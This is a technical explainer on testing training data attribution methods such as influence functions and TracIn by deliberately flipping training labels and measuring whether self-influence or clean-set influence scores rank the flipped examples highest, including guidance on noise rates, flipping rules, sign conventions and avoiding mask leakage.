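# Testing training data attribution methods by flipping labels and checking whether the scores find them

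## What attribution scores are and why labels are flipped to test them

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a trained model's behaviour. A machine learning model, such as a spam filter, learns from a training set of examples, each of which pairs an input (the text of an email) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the output fits the label. The final parameters combine the effects of all the examples, with no record of which example had which effect.

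Someone whose email filter discarded an important message would want to know which training emails led to the mistake and whether any of them were mislabelled. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging models, selecting training data and paying data rights holders among the applications of attribution.

An attribution method takes a trained model, one training example and one target example (the example whose prediction someone wants to explain) and returns a number, the attribution score. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that scores from different methods can disagree substantially, so users need a way to tell a good method from a bad one. The true effects of training examples on predictions are rarely available to compare with the scores. A common substitute is to flip some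 training labels, train on the corrupted data, and check whether the scores separate the flipped examples from the clean ones.

### The leave-one-out effect and two kinds of score

Let the training set contain $n$ examples, $z_1$ to $z_n$, and let $L(z, \theta)$ stand for the loss on an example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training on the whole set gives parameters $\hat\theta$. Training on everything except $z_i$ gives $\hat\theta_{-i}$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on a target $z'$ is the change in the model's output that follows from removing $z_i$ and retraining. With the loss on the target as the output, it is

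$$\Delta(z_i, z') = L(z', \hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z', \hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that the loss on the target rises when $z_i$ is absent, so $z_i$ had been helping.

The influence function is an estimate of this effect that needs no retraining. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into wide use in machine learning. Their derivation starts by giving $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. Calculus then gives the rate at which the trained parameters move as $\epsilon$ grows from zero, namely $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$. Removing $z_i$ altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters should shift by about $-1/n$ times that rate. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the target's loss gives the estimate:

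$$\Delta(z_i, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z', \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes with that parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives averaged over the training set, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, where changing the parameters has little effect on the average loss over the other examples. The $\top$ transposes the first gradient so that the product is a single number. The influence function itself omits the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every training example and does not change their order.

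The sign of the score differs between papers. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the product because they report the effect of adding weight to an example, while Sindlinger and colleagues omit it because they report the effect of removing the example. The formula above follows the second convention, in which helpful examples score positive. Confusing the two conventions reverses the ranking of the training examples.

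The derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped training loss and a model trained until that loss reaches its lowest point. Logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the input features, satisfies this, but neural networks generally do not. Koh and Liang compared predicted with actual changes on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression the two matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. For this network, they added a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ (damping) to keep it invertible.

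TracIn, a method from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from the course of training instead of its end point. Each training step uses some examples and changes the loss on the target by a little. In the ideal version, the score of $z_i$ is the total drop in the target's loss over all the steps that used $z_i$. If each step uses a single example, these scores add up exactly to the whole fall in the target's loss between the start of training and the end. Tracing every step is impractical, so the usual version works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals:

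$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_k) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_k).$$

$K$ is the number of checkpoints, $\theta_k$ holds the parameters at checkpoint $k$, and $\eta_k$ is the step size used around then. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. The score is large when a training step on $z_i$ would also have lowered the loss on $z'$. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents of the target and examples with negative scores opponents.

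TracIn does not use a Hessian or estimate the leave-one-out effect. For example, if the training set holds two copies of the same email, deleting one changes almost nothing because the model still learns the same thing from the other. The leave-one-out effect of each copy is therefore near zero, but TracIn credits both. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of their method, and it probably is one for someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from.

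### Why the true effects are hard to obtain

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of $n$ examples takes $n$ retrainings on top of the original run. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had only 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST, a size they chose because repeated retraining took so much compute. Computing scores has since become far more efficient. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) computed influence-function scores on a language model with 70 billion parameters, across 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. To compare scores with the outputs of retrained models, the paper used GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, and retrained it on subsets of the data instead of leaving out one example at a time.

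Randomness in training also makes it hard to measure the effect of a single example. Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one example shifts that distribution slightly, but the difference between one run with the example and one run without it comes mostly from the randomness in training.

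Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effect of removing one training image can be distinguished from the randomness of training. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 digit images and on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed each training image in turn, repeated the training from ten random starting points, and took five late checkpoints from each run. For every pair of training and test images, they then computed a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if removal made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the average fell to 0.025 on the digits but only to 0.487 on CIFAR-10. These training sets were tiny, and a single example matters even less in larger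 ones.

An earlier study by K and Søgaard (2021), *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, supports the same conclusion. They correlated the leave-one-out effects from pairs of runs that differed only in initial parameters, only in data order, or only in batch size. All the correlations were below 0.15.

Attribution scores are no more stable across training runs than the effects they estimate. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. The first image received a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, after they averaged over the randomness in one of their digit experiments, no method's scores correlated with the true leave-one-out effects. A weak correlation of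 that kind is hard to interpret because the cause may be the method or noise in the measured effects.

### What a flipped label supplies

Flipping labels replaces the measured truth with one that the experimenter creates. The experimenter starts with data whose labels are trustworthy, changes a chosen fraction of them to wrong ones, and records the changes in a list called the corruption mask. Examples with changed labels are called flipped examples, and the fraction of training labels that are wrong afterwards is the noise rate. Flipping gives the experimenter a reason to expect one group of examples to have larger effects than another, though it doesn't measure the size of any single effect. Checking that expectation takes one training run instead of $n$.

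*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses the test for this reason, in settings where measuring per-example effects accurately would take too much compute. Its CIFAR-10 experiments use a 20% noise rate, compute the scores from the labels the model was trained on, and use the corruption mask only to grade the scores. Nguyen and colleagues class such tests as indirect evaluation, as opposed to direct comparison with leave-one-out retraining.

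The score most often put to the test is self-influence, the attribution score of a training example for its own loss. The target $z'$ is then the training example $z_i$ itself, with whatever label it carries in the training set. For the influence function and for TracIn this gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_k) \rVert^2,$$

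where the double bars denote the length of the gradient. The first expression estimates, up to the factor $1/n$, how much worse the model would fit this example's label if the example had not been in the training set.

The argument that flipped examples should score high on this measure has four premises:

1. The rest of the training set does not support a wrong label. Similar inputs mostly carry the right label and pull the model towards it.
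2. If the model fits the wrong label, it therefore does so only because that example is present.
3. Removing a flipped example would raise the loss on it sharply, whereas removing a clean example would change little, because its neighbours teach the same thing.
4. A sound attribution score is large where the effect of removal is large.

A spam filter's training set might contain 200 near-identical advertisements for cheap watches, one of which the experimenter has relabelled "not spam". A filter trained without one of the other 199 still classifies the omitted email as spam. If the relabelled email is omitted instead, the loss on its false label goes up, because every similar email left in the data is labelled spam.

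The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explains that a unique training example has only itself to lower its loss, and that mislabelled examples are typically unique. A footnote adds the condition that wrong labels must be few and unsystematic. By contrast, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that the model and the rest of the data support clean examples well. The first two premises concern the data and the model, and only the fourth concerns the attribution method. A sound score can therefore do badly on the test when one of the first two is false.

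For logistic regression the algebra bears the argument out. Koh and Liang write out the influence function for this model, and setting the target equal to the training example reduces their expression (without its minus sign) to

$$(1 - p_i)^2 \; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the list of input features and $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the label the example carries. Suppose the model gives a clean email's label a probability of 0.95 and a flipped email's label a probability of 0.2. The first factor is then 0.0025 for the clean email and 0.64 for the flipped one, a ratio of 256. The second factor does not involve the example's own label directly. It is large when the email has an unusual combination of features, which few others in the training set share.

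Neural networks have no such simple formula, but the same pattern often appears in them. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports a test with 5,000 flipped labels, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The mislabeled images had on average 5.12 times the self-influence of the clean ones. The top fifth of the self-influence ranking contained 94.1% of the mislabeled images, compared with about 20% expected in a random fifth.

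### The 2017 spam experiment

Most later versions of the test are based on the last experiment in Koh and Liang's paper. It used Enron1, a public collection of emails labeled as spam or legitimate, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. Koh and Liang represented each email as a bag of words, meaning the words it contains without their order, and classified them with logistic regression. They then flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails, about 415.

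Next they simulated a person with limited time who checks the training emails one by one and corrects any wrong labels. They compared three orders of inspection: by self-influence, starting with the emails that most influenced the model; by training loss, starting with the emails the model fitted worst; and at random. None of these orders used the test emails. Koh and Liang chose self-influence over influence on test predictions because a person cleaning a training set does not have the test set available.

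Koh and Liang plotted the share of flipped labels found and the accuracy on the test emails against the share of the training set inspected. Checking training examples in order of self-influence did better than the other two orders and repaired the data with few checks. They ran the whole procedure 40 times with a different random set of flipped labels each time, and the share of flips found varied too little between repeats to see on the plot.

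The result is solid for this model and this kind of error, but the setting was close to ideal for the method. Logistic regression meets the assumptions behind the influence function, and random flips in a set of thousands of emails satisfy the condition that errors be few and unsystematic.

Koh and Liang present the spam experiment as a use of influence functions, alongside the diagnosis of a hospital readmission model. Its stated purpose was to help human experts decide which labels to look at first, so the relevant measure is how many errors a person finds per email checked. To test whether influence functions are accurate, they instead compared the estimates with actual retraining on MNIST.

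Later researchers used the experiment for a different purpose, to evaluate attribution methods. Pruthi and colleagues cite it, along with a similar experiment from a 2018 paper on another attribution method, as an established evaluation, and use it to rank TracIn against both earlier methods. They reason that an effective method should place mislabelled examples near the top, so the share it recovers measures its effectiveness. They add that people may well detect mislabelled examples by means unrelated to influence.

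Flipping labels to test attribution methods is now routine. Panda and colleagues flipped 20% of the MNIST labels and compared four methods by the share of flips recovered. Their own method matched TracIn and beat influence functions by 3.83% on average. Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10% of the labels in each of their datasets, retrained, and counted the flips among the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of examples. Studies like these use the number of errors found as evidence about the attribution score itself, and they rely on that number more than was done in 2017.

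### The steps in order

1. Take a training set with labels that you have good reason to trust.
2. Choose a noise rate, change that fraction of the labels to wrong ones, and store the corruption mask.
3. Train the model on the corrupted data.
4. Compute an attribution score, usually self-influence, for every training example. Use the labels as they now stand and keep the mask out of the calculation.
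5. Rank the training examples from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Grade the ranking against the mask, for example by AUC-ROC, the probability that a random flipped example scores higher than a random clean one.
7. Grade simpler rankings, such as training loss and random order, in the same way.
8. Repeat from step 2 with new random flips, new starting parameters and a new order of the data.

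## Choosing which labels to flip, how many, and how to train afterwards

To test an attribution method this way, the experimenter must decide how to choose which labels to flip, how many to flip and how to train the model afterwards. Each decision can raise or lower the AUC-ROC even if the attribution method stays the same, so published results are comparable only when these decisions match.

### The flipping rule

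Experimenters usually pick the examples to flip at random from the whole training set. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), for example, flips a random 10%. Flips concentrated in a subgroup behave differently because they can reinforce one another. With three or more classes, experimenters also have to choose which wrong label to give each example, whereas a two-class problem such as spam detection has only one wrong label.

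The simplest rule draws the new label uniformly from the wrong classes, so a photo of a cat is as likely to be relabeled "ship" as "dog". *KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) changes 20% of labels at random to other classes. The uniform rule needs no extra model or annotators and produces exactly the intended number of wrong labels. It also comes closest to meeting the condition that errors be few and unsystematic.

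A variant draws the new label from all the classes, including the original one. Some of the selected examples then keep their correct label. With $K$ classes and a nominal rate $r$, the actual noise rate is

$$r\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For ten classes, a nominal flip rate of 20% changes only 18% of the labels. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule with a nominal 30%, which gives 15% in its two-class datasets. The variant is harmless if the corruption mask marks only labels that changed. If the mask marks every selected example, a share $1/K$ of the examples marked as flipped still have correct labels, and even a perfect detector reaches an AUC-ROC of only $1 - 1/(2K)$, which is 0.95 for ten classes and 0.75 for two.

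Pruthi and colleagues wanted errors that resemble real ones. They first trained a model on the correct labels, then gave each selected example the wrong class that this model scored highest. For example, an image of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog would be labeled "dog". This rule requires an extra training run, and the flips depend on which classes that one model confuses, so a comparison between model architectures should use the same flipped labels for all of them.

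Class-dependent rules flip the labels of each class mainly to particular other classes. In the extreme case, pairflip noise, every flipped "cat" label becomes "dog". Errors by human annotators are the most realistic option. For example, CIFAR-10N supplies three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training image, and the mask marks the images where the human label differs from the original one. But the experimenter can't set the noise rate freely and has to trust the original labels.

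The rule for choosing the wrong label affects how hard flipped labels are to find. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong, and that the model has learned how often each label occurs for each kind of image without memorising individual flips. Under the uniform rule, the model gives the label "ship" on a cat photo a probability of about 0.2/9, or 2.2%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 3.8. Under pairflip noise, the model gives "dog" a probability of 20%, so the flipped cat has a loss of only 1.6. A typical clean cat has a loss of 0.22 in both cases, but a blurred or unusual one can easily reach 1.6.

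Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, measured the difference by letting each method flag as many examples as there were errors and calculating the share of errors it missed. The table gives their results for two simple scores from the end of training, the loss and the margin. The margin is the amount by which the model's score for the highest-scoring other class exceeds its score for the given label.

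| Dataset | Errors | Missed by loss | Missed by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, uniform | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, pairflip | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, uniform | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, pairflip | 49.3% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10N | 9%, human | 33.9% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | 40%, human | 15.8% | 15.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the loss does better than the margin under uniform flips but much worse under pairflip noise, so the flipping rule can change which score does better. Results on the human errors are harder to compare because the noise rates differ. A random order would miss 91% of the errors at a 9% noise rate and 80% at a 20% rate, but that difference explains only a small part of the rise from 9.0% to 33.9%.

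Structured label errors are harder to detect than uniform ones on average, though not on every dataset. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) found in *AQuA* that uniform errors were among the easiest to detect, and that errors that depend on the class or the individual example were harder. For one margin-based detector, switching from uniform to class-dependent errors lowered detection accuracy (a weighted F1 score out of 100) from 76.0 to 29.1 on a crop classification dataset, but raised it from 73.3 to 93.5 on CIFAR-10. George and colleagues compared uniform noise with the mistakes of automatic labelling rules on the same text and tabular datasets. Filtering out suspected errors worked less well on the mistakes made by rules, whose patterns often look like real patterns in the data.

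The best main condition for testing an attribution method is to flip labels to wrong classes chosen uniformly at random, because a failure there is hard to blame on the data. A second run with pairflip noise, or with flips to the highest-scoring wrong class, shows whether a method that does well can also find harder errors. Anyone who claims that a method can clean real datasets should also test it on human labeling errors.

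### The noise rate

Most published tests flip 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) used 5% in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. Koh and Liang used 10% in their spam experiment, Pruthi and colleagues also used 10%, and Panda and colleagues used 20%.

Too few flips make the result imprecise. If a method places 80% of the flips in the top fifth of its ranking, the standard error of that share is about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / m}$ for $m$ flips. That is 4 percentage points with 100 flips and 0.6 with 5,000. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped the labels of 100 of its 1,000 training images. All the methods it compared had similar AUC-ROCs, with its own the highest, but a single set of 100 flips cannot settle small differences between methods.

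Fixing the number of flips in advance also helps. Flipping each of 1,000 labels independently with 10% probability gives 100 flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Flipping too many labels makes the model too inaccurate to be useful. When Pruthi and colleagues flipped 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Scores computed on the model trained with flipped labels become less informative about the model trained on the original labels as the difference between the two grows.

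A high noise rate also weakens the reason for expecting flipped examples to score high. If the experimenter relabels 80 of the 200 watch advertisements from the earlier example instead of one, removing any one of the 80 leaves 79 others from which the model can learn the same mistake. The problem is smaller with more classes if the flips are spread evenly over the wrong labels. At a 40% noise rate with ten classes, 60% of a class's examples keep the right label and only 4.4% get any particular wrong one.

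When class sizes are unequal, flipping even 10% of the labels can make most of the smaller class's labels wrong. Suppose that 1% of transactions are fraudulent and the experimenter flips a random 10% of all labels. False fraud labels then make up 9.9% of the dataset and true ones 0.9%, so about 92% of the fraud labels are wrong. Flipping the same share of each class doesn't help, since it gives the same proportions. The experimenter can instead flip equal numbers in both directions or balance the classes first. Pickler and colleagues kept one fraudulent transaction for every two legitimate ones in their fraud dataset.

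Flipping 10% of the labels is a sensible default for a training set of 5,000 examples or more, which gives at least 500 flips. With 50,000 examples, flipping 5% still gives 2,500 flips and disturbs the model less. Flipping 20% makes sense mainly for small training sets or for comparison with earlier work. Goswami and colleagues tested 2%, 10% and 40%, and consider noise in more than half of the labels unrealistic.

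### Errors already in the data

The mask marks every unflipped example as clean, but some of those labels were already wrong. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used benchmark datasets.

Let $e$ be the fraction of supposedly clean examples whose labels are wrong, and suppose that a perfect detector gives them the same range of scores as the flips. In each comparison behind the AUC-ROC, the "clean" example really is clean with probability $1 - e$, and the flip always wins. With probability $e$ it is an old error, and the flip wins half the time. The highest possible AUC-ROC is therefore

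$$(1 - e) \times 1 + e \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{e}{2}.$$

For $e$ = 3% the ceiling is 0.985, so a method that scores 0.98 can barely improve, and one that scores 0.995 is probably detecting something particular to the artificial flips. This ceiling assumes that the old errors score like the flips. It falls to 0.97 if they always score higher than the flips and rises to 1 if they always score lower.

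In two-class data, flipping a label that was already wrong makes it right. If the same fraction $e$ of the flipped examples were wrong beforehand, those examples now have correct labels, and the ceiling drops from $1 - e/2$ to $1 - e$.

Old errors distort measures more when those measures cover only the top of the ranking. With 10% flips and $e$ = 3%, the old errors make up 2.7% of the training set. A perfect detector puts all 12.7% of wrong labels first, in no particular order, so the top 10% contains only 79% of the flips. With 5% flips, the top 5% contains 64% of them, and with 20% flips, the top 20% contains 89%. This is a reason to avoid very low flip rates on data whose original labels may be unreliable.

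Experimenters can estimate $e$ by having people check a random sample of the unflipped labels. They should not check only the examples that one method ranks highest, because correcting those would favour that method over the others.

### Training on the corrupted labels

The model has to be trained from scratch on the corrupted labels. The flipped labels have no effect on a model trained on the original ones, so its scores could show only that its predictions differ from the flipped labels.

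Researchers usually choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by measuring accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. Pickler and colleagues used a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training data, because in practice a clean one would require manual labelling. George and colleagues tried both clean and noisy validation sets when choosing the settings of a pipeline that removes suspected errors before training. The pipeline usually beat training on all the data when the validation set was clean, but it brought no improvement when the set was noisy, and the selected settings often removed nothing. Either kind is acceptable in a flipped-label test, but the choice affects when training stops and therefore how closely the model fits the flipped labels.

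The experimenter should record training accuracy separately for flipped and clean examples, counting a prediction as correct when it matches the label used in training. Overall accuracy can hide whether the network fitted the flipped labels. Pruthi and colleagues report 99.6% training accuracy on their corrupted CIFAR-10 data. Since 10% of the labels were flipped, the network must have fitted at least 96% of the flips. On corrupted MNIST their network reached 89.94%, so it could have fitted nearly all the clean examples and none of the flips, or about 90% of each. This matters because flipped examples can get low scores once the network has memorised their labels.

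Saving checkpoints during training lets the experimenter compute scores at several stages without retraining. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Pruthi and colleagues used every 30th checkpoint from a run of 270 epochs. The mislabelled examples ranked near the top varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very start and the gradients are too small to add much after convergence.

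Repeating the test with new masks shows how much the result depends on the choice of flips. Repeating it with new random seeds, which set the starting parameters and data order, shows how much the result depends on the training run. A design with five masks and three seeds for each takes 15 training runs and separates the two effects. Every method under comparison should score the same 15 models, so that no method benefits from an easier mask. Koh and Liang needed only new masks, because regularised logistic regression reaches the same solution from any starting point. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds and reported standard deviations.

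### Keeping the mask out of scoring and tuning

Neither the scores nor the settings of the attribution method may depend on the mask, because nobody has it in real use. Using the mask to choose settings is easier to overlook than the obvious mistake of using it to compute scores.

An attribution method's settings can change its results a lot. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, judged methods by how well their scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this measure. Epoch 5 was the best training epoch for a small network on MNIST but a poor one for a larger network on a two-class version of CIFAR. Their measure requires many retrainings, whereas grading a ranking against a mask of flipped labels takes almost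 no time, so researchers may be tempted to try many settings and report the one with the highest AUC-ROC.

Reporting the setting that best finds the flips inflates the result in two ways. First, part of the gain is luck. If 20 settings all have a true AUC-ROC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 will score about 0.94 on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same flips and their errors are correlated. Second, the rest of the gain is real on this dataset, but a user who doesn't know which labels are wrong could not have found the setting that produced it.

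*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the top-ranked scores. It uses the top 10 for one architecture and the top 100 for another because those values worked best for detecting mislabelled data. If it used the same flipped labels to choose these values and to compute the final AUC-ROC, the reported result is biased upward.

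Pickler and colleagues show how much tuning can change a comparison. They tuned each detector on a small part of the training data with known errors and evaluated it on a separate 90%. On the data with 9% human errors, the miss rate of a clustering method fell from 44.5% to 26.2%, even with a tuning set of only 1% of the training data. Their best method improved only from 23.3% to 22.9%. Tuning the clustering method but leaving its rival at the default settings would make the gap look much smaller than it is when neither is tuned. The true noise rate also comes from the mask, and Pickler and colleagues acknowledge giving it to the clustering method as a best case.

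Data leakage is especially likely to distort small gains. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested whether changing suspicious labels improves a classifier. An early version of the experiment showed a small gain in test AUC. Once leakage from the validation set was corrected, the changes in AUC ranged from −0.0055 to +0.0001.

The safest approach is to fix every setting before looking at the mask, using the defaults from the method's original paper or values tuned on a different dataset. For damping, Wang and colleagues offer a rule that needs neither retraining nor a mask. For each candidate value $\lambda$ it computes

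$$\xi_\lambda = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the model's output on a validation example, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $F$ is a substitute for the Hessian built from the training gradients. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is large enough to dominate $F$. The rule averages the ratio over the validation examples and picks the $\lambda$ that brings this average closest to 0.5. In six settings, the chosen value did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. Wang and colleagues checked it against retrained models, so whether it helps detect flipped labels is still an open question.

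If the method has to be tuned on flipped labels, the experimenter should use one mask for tuning and a new mask, with a newly trained model, for the final result. That result will still describe a method tuned with known errors, and most users won't have known errors to tune on.

### What to report

Another researcher can repeat the test only if the report states:

- the dataset, the number of training examples after any subsampling, and the estimated rate of errors before flipping
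- the flipping rule, including the model or table of class confusions that chose the wrong labels
- the nominal noise rate, the actual share of labels changed and the number of flips, with the mask itself or the code and seed that generate it
- the model architecture, the training settings, the rule for stopping, and whether the validation labels were clean
- training accuracy on flipped and clean examples separately, at each checkpoint used for scoring
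- test accuracy with and without the flips
- the exact score and its sign convention, with the damping, checkpoints and layers used
- how the experimenter chose each of those settings, and on which data
- the number of masks and seeds, and how much the result varied across each

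## Choosing which attribution score to test

An attribution method applied to $n$ training examples and $m$ targets produces an $n \times m$ table of scores. The flipped-label test ranks training examples, so it needs a single number for each. The experimenter has to decide how to get that number from the table, and this decision can matter as much as the choice of method.

### Self-influence and clean-set influence

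Let $S(z_i, z')$ be the score of training example $z_i$ on target $z'$. Most tests use one of two numbers:

$$\text{self-influence}(z_i) = S(z_i, z_i), \qquad \text{clean-set influence}(z_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} S(z_i, v_j).$$

The targets $v_1$ to $v_m$ are trusted examples, whose labels someone has verified and which took no part in training.

Clean-set influence measures how much a training example helps or harms predictions on other, correctly labelled inputs. The watch advertisement relabelled "not spam" has high self-influence, and it also makes the filter more likely to let other watch advertisements through, so it harms predictions on those in the clean set.

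Self-influence needs only the model and its training data. Clean-set influence also needs trusted examples, which take effort to label and give the method extra information. Comparing one method's self-influence with another's clean-set influence is therefore uneven. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) computes both scores and calls clean-set influence "validation influence". *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018) uses the influence of training labels on trusted examples as a baseline for its own error-finding method. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) sums influence only over the test examples that the model gets wrong.

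With influence functions, self-influence takes more computation than clean-set influence. Koh and Liang multiply the inverse Hessian by the target's gradient once per target, then combine the result with the gradient of every training example. For clean-set influence, the experimenter can first add up the gradients of all the trusted examples, so one multiplication is enough. For self-influence, each of the $n$ training examples is its own target, so it takes $n$ multiplications. TracIn's self-influence needs only the length of each example's gradient at each checkpoint.

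### Which direction marks an error

If a positive score means the training example lowers the target's loss, flipped examples should have high self-influence and low, usually negative, clean-set influence. The experimenter therefore reverses the sign of clean-set influence before computing AUC-ROC, so that high values indicate errors. Many papers use the opposite convention, in which a positive score means the example raises the loss.

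| Source | A positive score means that the training example | Clean-set score expected for a flipped example |
|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | lowers the target's loss | negative |
| *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* | lowers the validation loss | negative |
| Koh and Liang | raises the target's loss | positive |
| *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* | contributes to errors on test examples | positive |
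| *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* | has a label that raises the loss on trusted examples | positive |

Koh and Liang's minus sign also reverses the sign of self-influence, so every example's self-influence is zero or negative, and flipped examples have the most negative values. *Integrated Influence* therefore uses the negative of self-influence to indicate a wrong label.

An experimenter can check a piece of software's sign convention without the corruption mask by computing self-influence for a few training examples. If the values are positive, positive scores mean "helpful" throughout the table. The check works because the product underlying self-influence, $g^\top H^{-1} g$, is positive for any nonzero gradient $g$ as long as the Hessian is positive definite, which enough damping guarantees.

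Reversing a ranking turns an AUC-ROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so a result of 0.1 usually means that the sign is wrong. The experimenter should choose the sign before looking at the mask. Otherwise, reversing the ranking can make a worthless score with an AUC-ROC of 0.47 look slightly useful at 0.53. Ranking by absolute value avoids the problem for self-influence but not for clean-set influence, where it puts the most helpful examples at the top alongside the most harmful.

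### What self-influence measures

Most neural network classifiers end in a softmax layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers $h$, its features. The last layer multiplies them by a table of weights $W$ to get one number per class, the logits $a = Wh$, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{a_{c'}}}.$$

Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label, which equals $-\sum_c y_c a_c + \log \sum_c e^{a_c}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $a_c$ is $p_c - y_c$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ck}$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,h_k$. In other words, the gradient is the residual $p - y$ times the features $h$. For two examples $i$ and $j$, multiplying the gradients entry by entry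 and summing gives

$$\big[(p_i - y_i) \cdot (p_j - y_j)\big]\,\big[h_i \cdot h_j\big],$$

and setting $j = i$ gives the self-influence

$$\lVert p_i - y_i \rVert^2 \, \lVert h_i \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the model gives a photo of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "ship". If the label is "cat", the first factor is $0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.017$. If the experimenter has changed the label to "ship" and the model has not learned the change, the first factor is $0.90^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.98^2 = 1.78$, about 106 times as large. The second factor is the same for both labels.

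This score is close to the training loss. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the assigned label, the loss depends only on $p$, and the first factor lies between $(1-p)^2$ and $2(1-p)^2$. At a single checkpoint, ranking by this score therefore differs from ranking by loss mainly because of the length of the features, which carries no direct information about the label. Doubling the length of an image's features quadruples its score. TracIn adds up the score over several checkpoints, so it also reflects how badly the model fitted the label earlier in training.

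The formula covers only the last layer, which is often the only layer experimenters use, as Pruthi and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. For the whole network, the squared feature length is replaced by a table of how strongly the parameters affect each pair of logits, and the residual enters as before. The weight given to each layer can change the result considerably. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learned one weight per group of parameters and tested self-influence on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels corrupted. The weights raised TracIn's AUC-ROC from 0.544 to 0.615 on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and from 0.713 to 0.836 on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

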